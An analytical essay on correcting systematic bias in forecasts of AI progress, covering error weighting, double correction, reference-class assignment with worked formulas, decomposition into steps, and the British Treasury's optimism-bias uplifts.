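When a bias can change sign, recent errors should get more weight. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes one of the simplest methods economic forecasters have tried, which is to correct the next forecast by the average of the last few errors. This works only if recent errors are a reliable guide to the next one, and a fair test can use only errors that were public when the forecast came out.

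An even simpler method adds half of the latest error to the next forecast. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, illustrate it with monthly forecasts of air travel in 1953. The average of two forecasting methods was 21 units too low in March and 20 too low in April. Adding half of March's error to the April forecast would have cut April's error to 9.5. In May, however, the uncorrected forecast was 3 units too high, and adding half of April's error made it 13 too high. Over the year, the correction lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 103, because the gains during long runs of errors in one direction outweighed the losses when the direction changed.

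They found that a fraction of about one half also worked well for American professional forecasts of the economy. But most of the benefit disappeared when the forecasts looked four quarters ahead or when the latest available error was old. AI surveys usually ask about a date a year or more away, where this correction helped least. Errors in AI forecasts may persist for longer than errors in forecasts of inflation or growth, but the reversals by Cotra and the AI Futures Project are not encouraging.

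A gentler approach keeps all past errors and halves their weight with each year of age. Suppose a class had an average error of +0.8 three years ago, +0.3 two years ago and −0.3 last year. The plain average is +0.27. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, it is

(0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.3) / 1.75 = +0.03,

so the forecaster would make almost no correction.

Discounting older questions reduces the effective sample size. If every year supplies the same number of questions and their errors are independent, halving the weights each year makes even an endless record only as informative as three equally weighted years of questions. The formula for partial pooling should use this smaller sample size, so the estimated shift for a class whose bias changes quickly relies more on data from the other classes.

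### Forecasters who have already corrected themselves

The most predictable reason for a bias to shrink or reverse is that forecasters notice it. Suppose a panel had a bias of b and has since removed a fraction k of it, leaving (1 − k)b. A reader who still corrects for the full b leaves the forecasts off by kb in the opposite direction. Since a shift helps only if it is less than twice the remaining bias, this double correction makes the forecasts worse whenever k is above one half.

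Of the people on the 2025 survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low. The later group's median was about 10 points too high, so adding 30 points to it would have increased the error to about 40 points.

Revenue forecasts are at risk of the same mistake. Cotra knew in January 2026 that she had underestimated revenue, and she accounted for the companies' recent growth when she forecast $110 billion. She described that as roughly a fivefold rise, although it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion reached in December 2025. Multiplying her new forecast by the previous year's ratio of outcome to forecast, 30.5/17, would give $197 billion. That may prove close to the result, but the adjustment would count much of the same evidence twice.

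The safest way to avoid double correction is to ask forecasters how they arrived at their numbers. If a panellist says they doubled the trend because their earlier forecasts were too low, the old correction should not be added. Without explanations, comparing the same people's answers to a repeated question shows how far their forecasts have moved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made such a comparison possible. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of historical technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel became more bullish about AI as a whole between the two surveys. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

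The rise in the panel's general outlook did not mean that the panel had corrected its forecasts of time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that AI had almost reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecast for the 80% time horizon before that same spring survey closed. A reader who skipped the upward correction because of the general rise would have left the time-horizon forecasts too low.

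## How a new question is assigned to a class

Before using a class-specific shift, a forecaster must decide which class the new question belongs to. Many AI questions fit several classes, and past forecasts in those classes may have erred in opposite directions.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises when an event fits several descriptions and its probability depends on which one is used. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has one chance of reaching 90 when classed with smokers and another when classed with runners. Many philosophers think the problem refutes frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem.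 If he is right, a forecaster who relies on judgement instead of averages still has to decide which past errors are relevant.

The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently in that situation, although they cannot solve it for a single case. An organisation that corrects hundreds of AI forecasts could try several ways of sorting them and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors on later questions, but someone correcting a forecast of the date of human-level AI has only one case.

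### Questions that fit several classes

The earlier example with four classes used invented biases of +0.5 for revenue and −0.4 for robots. Suppose a panel with those biases forecasts that driverless taxis will provide 500,000 rides a week. If this counts as a robot forecast, the corrected figure is 335,000. But passengers pay for their rides, so it could also count as a revenue forecast, which would make the corrected figure 824,000.

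Several real questions have the same difficulty.

| Question | Possible class | Correction that past errors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's revenue | Economic indicators | Lower it slightly |
| | Sales of AI products | Raise it |
| Driverless-taxi rides per week | Robots | Lower it |
| | Near-term plans of a company with a working service | Little or none |
| The risk level a company declares for its model | AI capabilities | Raise it |
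| | Effects on the world | Lower it, under the rule from 2023 |
| | Company decisions | Unknown |
| An AI-written paper in a leading journal | Mathematics | Raise it |
| | Work handed over to agents | No clear direction |

The reasons people gave for their forecasts sometimes point to a narrower class. One example is the 2025 survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could qualify for the higher level by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued, probably correctly, that models would struggle to produce truly new threats. They also expected models to give novices little help, but this seems to have been wrong for GPT-5.2.

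Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the same kind of help. The best class for this question may therefore be "help for novices in biology", which is neither a benchmark nor a measure of adoption. Its upward correction would be based on very little data.

The journal paper, one of Cotra's ten tasks, is harder to classify because AI has done much better at the mathematics than at the writing. In a footnote on Planned Obsolescence, she said that agents write so poorly that the task might still not be done in December. A forecaster who classed the question as mathematics would have raised the probability, but might still have got the answer wrong because of the writing.

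The word "paper" is also a poor guide to a question's class, because a question about "an AI-written research paper" could resolve either way depending on the field. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, but no program can confirm that an experiment was worth running. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers on AI research written by leading agents.

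### Rival dividing lines

Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament divided questions by subject matter. According to Open Philanthropy, his four categories followed the types of question already in the tournament, so he did not invent them to fit the forecasting errors. But they are too broad for current forecasts. Revenue and economic growth would both count as economic, yet panels' forecasts have been far too low on revenue and about right on growth. Splitting the category would fix that, but if every later exception led to another split, each class would eventually contain a single question. The classes would then fit past results perfectly without helping to predict anything.

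Questions could also be classed as digital or physical. This division explains why the same pool of researchers expected a laundry-folding robot too early and AI-proved theorems too late. It doesn't explain why forecast errors differ among revenue, employment and programming scores, which are all digital.

Many people prefer to separate capability from adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the use of AI lags far behind its invention where safety matters. Sarma and colleagues add a third stage, societal transformation, and attribute much of the disagreement about human-level AI to people forecasting different stages.

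Sarma and colleagues' main example shows how easily a forecaster can put a question in the wrong class. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. A forecaster who moved the 2116 date to allow for slow adoption would be correcting for something respondents had been told to ignore.

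The remaining candidate for a dividing line is how easy a task is to specify and check. Cotra remarked that her easily specified milestones were also easier for AI, which suggests this division. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid.

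A task that is easy to specify can still be hard to check. A budget, a date and a guest list specify most of a wedding, but nobody can fully check an agent's arrangements until the day of the wedding. We also cannot tell from Cotra's tasks how much ease of specification matters, because hardly any of them were vague. AI's early success at some of them is therefore weak evidence about a job such as running an office, where part of the work is deciding what needs doing.

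### Whether the lines fit the errors

In their simplest forms, the last three lines imply that forecasts are too low when a question is digital, about capability or easy to check, and too high otherwise. The table compares this pattern with eight errors from different parts of the record.

| Forecast | Error | Digital or physical | Capability or adoption | Easy or hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
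| MATH score, 2022 | Too low | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| AI-written school essay, survey of 2022 | Too low | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too high | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Recognising altered images, 2022 | Too high | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Too low | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |
| Public concern about technology, 2025 | Too high | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
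| Laundry-folding robot, survey of 2016 | Too high | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |
| City taxi service, Brooks in 2018 | Too low | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear |

The table omits many benchmarks on which forecasts were too low and all three lines fit, so it cannot be used to rank the lines. It does show that no line is reliable enough to determine the direction of a correction by itself.

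Ease of checking may also predict how fast AI will improve better than it predicts how wrong the forecasts will be. If forecasters already expect rapid progress on checkable tasks, their forecasts need no correction for it. Respondents who overestimated the top SWE-bench Verified score had argued that the benchmark's coding tasks suited reasoning models and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of their range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, close to the median forecast of 88%, but no single model had solved that many.

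People drew some of these lines after seeing the results, which is another reason for caution. If the directions of eight errors were random, a given dividing line would have a 14% chance of matching at least six of them. With four unrelated lines, the chance that at least one would match that many is 46%.

Patel's version of the checkability argument has the best claim to have passed a test, because he published it in December 2025, before the surge in AI mathematics and in sales of coding agents. Both fit his account of how companies train models. Cotra and Kapoor's group commented after those events. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out in April 2025, before that year's revenue figures, which fit poorly with a simple split between capability and adoption. But their argument about safety is narrower than that split, and most AI revenue comes from uses where a mistake does not endanger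 anyone.

None of these writers gave an expected signed error for each side of the line. To test the distinction properly, forecasters would have to record each open question's class and the direction of the expected error before anyone knows the outcome. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests with newer models. If forecasters predict those results in advance, comparing the predictions with the results could show whether people overestimate AI on open-ended work or already know that AI is worse at it.

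### The cost of choosing the wrong class

Suppose there are two classes with biases of +b and −b, and the forecaster assigns questions to the right class with probability p. A full shift removes the bias when the class is right. When the class is wrong, the shift goes in the wrong direction and doubles the bias to 2b. The expected squared bias after a full shift is therefore

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (2b)² = 4(1 − p)b².

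With no shift, the average squared bias is b². The full shift reduces it only if 4(1 − p) is less than 1, so p, the probability of assigning the right class, must exceed 75%. Random variation in individual errors adds the same amount to the squared error with or without the shift, so it does not affect the comparison. A forecaster who assigns the right class 60% of the time has some information about the classes, but applying the full shift would still increase the average squared bias by 60%.

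The 75% threshold applies to squared errors. If the forecaster uses absolute errors and there is no random variation, a full shift helps whenever p exceeds 50%. With a lot of random variation, the threshold for absolute errors rises towards 75%.

A better method is to weight the two shifts by their probabilities:

p × b + (1 − p) × (−b) = (2p − 1)b.

The expected squared bias is then

p[b − (2p − 1)b]² + (1 − p)[−b − (2p − 1)b]² = 4p(1 − p)b².

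This is never more than b², and it equals b² only when p is 50% and the weighted shift is zero.

| Chance of the right class | No shift | Full shift | Weighted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

All figures are multiples of b². When p is 60%, the class is too uncertain to justify more than a small change. If b is 0.4 in log-odds, the full shift raises a 50% forecast to 60%, while the weighted shift raises it only to 52%.

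The same method works with any number of classes and any biases. The new question's expected bias is the average of the class biases, weighted by the probability that the question belongs to each class. Using this average as the single correction minimizes expected squared error. For the taxi forecast, a 60% weight on robots and 40% on revenue gives a correction of 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.5, or −0.04. This lowers the forecast from 500,000 rides to about 480,000, far from what either full correction would give.

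These weights need careful interpretation, because a taxi ride is both a robot's work and a sale. The 60% is the chance that the forecast's error will behave like past errors about robots, and the forecaster can easily overestimate it. If the forecaster believes the chance is q when it is really p, and q is above 50%, the weighted shift helps only if

q < 2p − 0.5.

If the true chance is 60%, any stated chance above 70% makes the corrected forecast worse than the uncorrected one. A stated chance of 90%, for example, raises the expected squared bias to 1.32b². A full shift is equivalent to a stated chance of 100%.

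Two people can partly check their accuracy by sorting the same questions separately. If each is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 62.5% of the questions. Lower agreement suggests that at least one of them is too unreliable to use full shifts. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since both may have read the same essay about benchmarks and adoption and made the same mistakes.

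### Forecasting each step separately

A forecaster can decompose a question into steps, estimate each one, and correct each estimate using past errors on similar steps, so the whole question doesn't have to go into one class. For many AI questions, the steps are whether AI can do the task, whether a company releases the system, how many people adopt it, and how the result is measured.

The 2025 forecasts for Cybench, the hacking test, show why the last step can matter. Epoch AI judged that many respondents had overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores.

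Suppose a respondent expects the best model to be capable of 80% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will publish its score. If no one does, the published record will stay at 50%, so the average forecast is 65%. If the result is 82%, a forecaster who treats the whole 17-point miss as a benchmark error will raise the next benchmark forecast by 17 points, even for a mathematics test whose results companies are eager to announce. Correcting only the estimated chance of publication avoids this. With a 90% chance, the original forecast would have been 77%, and the 80% capability forecast would have needed almost no change.

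Questions about declared risk levels also depend on the company continuing to use the same categories. When OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, the survey's question about it could no longer be answered, however well respondents had forecast how persuasive models would become.

For quantities, the steps multiply, so their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster expects driverless taxis to serve ten cities, with 300 cars in each and 20 rides per car per day, or 420,000 rides a week. The outcome is eight cities, with 400 cars in each and 22 rides per car per day, or 492,800 rides a week.

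| Step | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 10 | 8 | −0.22 |
| Cars per city | 300 | 400 | +0.29 |
| Daily rides per car | 20 | 22 | +0.10 |
| Weekly rides | 420,000 | 492,800 | +0.16 |

The error in the total is modest because larger errors of opposite sign partly cancel out. A forecaster who saw only the total would raise the next forecast of how many cities will have the service, even though it was already too high.

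Kapoor and colleagues describe a common objection to the idea that AI will quickly cure most diseases, which is that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI makes discovery twice as fast as expected, the total falls from 12 years to ten. Applying the same correction to the whole forecast would cut it to six.

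After a question is decomposed, each step still needs a class, and few people have kept records of forecasts about whether companies will publish a score. If the only data come from the same past questions, correcting each step by its average log error gives the same total correction as correcting the whole question by its average log error. Decomposition helps only when the forecaster has extra data on some of the steps, or when the new question combines them differently.

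Small mistakes can also compound. Overestimating four steps by 10% each makes their product 46% too high. But multiplying the probabilities of separate steps often gives too low a figure, because the steps tend to succeed together. If a company will release a hacking model exactly when it is confident in the model's abilities, and each event has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 50%, but multiplying gives 25%. The forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

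### The British Treasury's uplifts

The British government has long used class-specific shifts for public projects, because officials tend to underestimate costs and delays. Under its *Green Book* (2026), officials must raise their initial estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on their organisation's past forecasting errors, and also look at the errors on similar proposals elsewhere. An organisation without a record of its past errors can use generic percentages published by the Treasury.

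HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives the following starting values.

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

These figures, which the Treasury calls upper bounds, are the average past overruns at the stage when officials prepare an outline business case. A project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, has mostly unique characteristics, or is highly complex or difficult. A £100 million estimate becomes £124 million for a general hospital, which is a standard building, and £151 million for a specialist hospital, which is non-standard.

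Officials can apply those tests before construction begins, when nobody knows the overrun. Sorting AI questions would require similar tests, such as whether a computer can score the result or whether a company has already sold a similar product. People can still disagree about what words like "innovative" mean, and an official who wants a project approved has a reason to classify a difficult building as standard.

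For projects that mix standard and non-standard work, the Treasury weights the uplifts by each part's share of the cost. In its example, a building that is 30% non-standard and 70% standard gets 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24%, or 32.1%. AI corrections can be weighted by probability in the same way. However, the example does not meet the Treasury's own condition for mixing, that each kind of work should make up more than 35% of the project, so strictly the building should get the standard 24%. The cut-off also makes the uplift jump from 24% when the project is 34% non-standard to nearly 34% when it is 36% non-standard.

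Misclassifying a building does less damage than misclassifying an AI question can, because the uplifts for buildings all have the same sign. An official who always confused standard and non-standard buildings would miss the average overrun by 27 points each time. With no uplift, the misses would be 24 and 51 points. If the two types were equally common, the mean squared miss would be 729 with the wrong uplifts and about 1,589 with none. If AI forecasts run low in one class and high in another, adjusting them by class can be worse than leaving them unadjusted, even with a fairly accurate classifier.

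The rules are current, but the generic figures come from a 2002 study of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The official page for HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) lists no update since its publication. The Department for Transport has newer figures in *TAG A1.2 cost estimation* (2024). These fall as planning advances from the first business case to the last.

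| Type of project | First business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |

The transport department took these figures from a 2020 report that drew on 2,522 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. Even with this much data, a cost estimate can depend heavily on the choice of class. At the outline stage, the Treasury's generic figure raises the estimate for a £10 million software project to £30 million, while the transport department's figure raises it to £15 million. The department suggests building a new class for a project that fits none of its categories. Particularly novel schemes may need more than the standard uplift.

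The panel for a later review for the department, the *Transport Appraisal Review*, was still dissatisfied. It concluded that estimates of optimism bias have little value unless they distinguish accurately between projects and reflect details such as geology and permissions. It had also heard of cost estimates based on extremely outdated information. AI forecasters have far fewer resolved questions to work with, and their data go out of date much faster.

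The Treasury also guards against correcting twice by having officials start with the full uplift and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past overruns. In one example, the uplift falls from 51% to 39% after a hospital's planners hire experienced contractors, reuse a proven design and improve the business case. Officials need clear evidence of such improvements, preferably independently checked, before they reduce the uplift. The same requirement could apply to claims that an AI panel has learned from its earlier misses.

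The generic guidance has no percentages for shortfalls in benefits, because Mott MacDonald found too little data. Where officials have no other evidence, the Treasury tells them to work out how far benefits could fall before the project would stop being worthwhile. Forecasters can do the same calculation for an AI question that fits no class. A city that needs more than 300,000 driverless taxi rides a week to justify building charging stations can build them whether the forecast is 335,000 or 824,000, so it does not have to decide whether the question belongs with robots or revenue.
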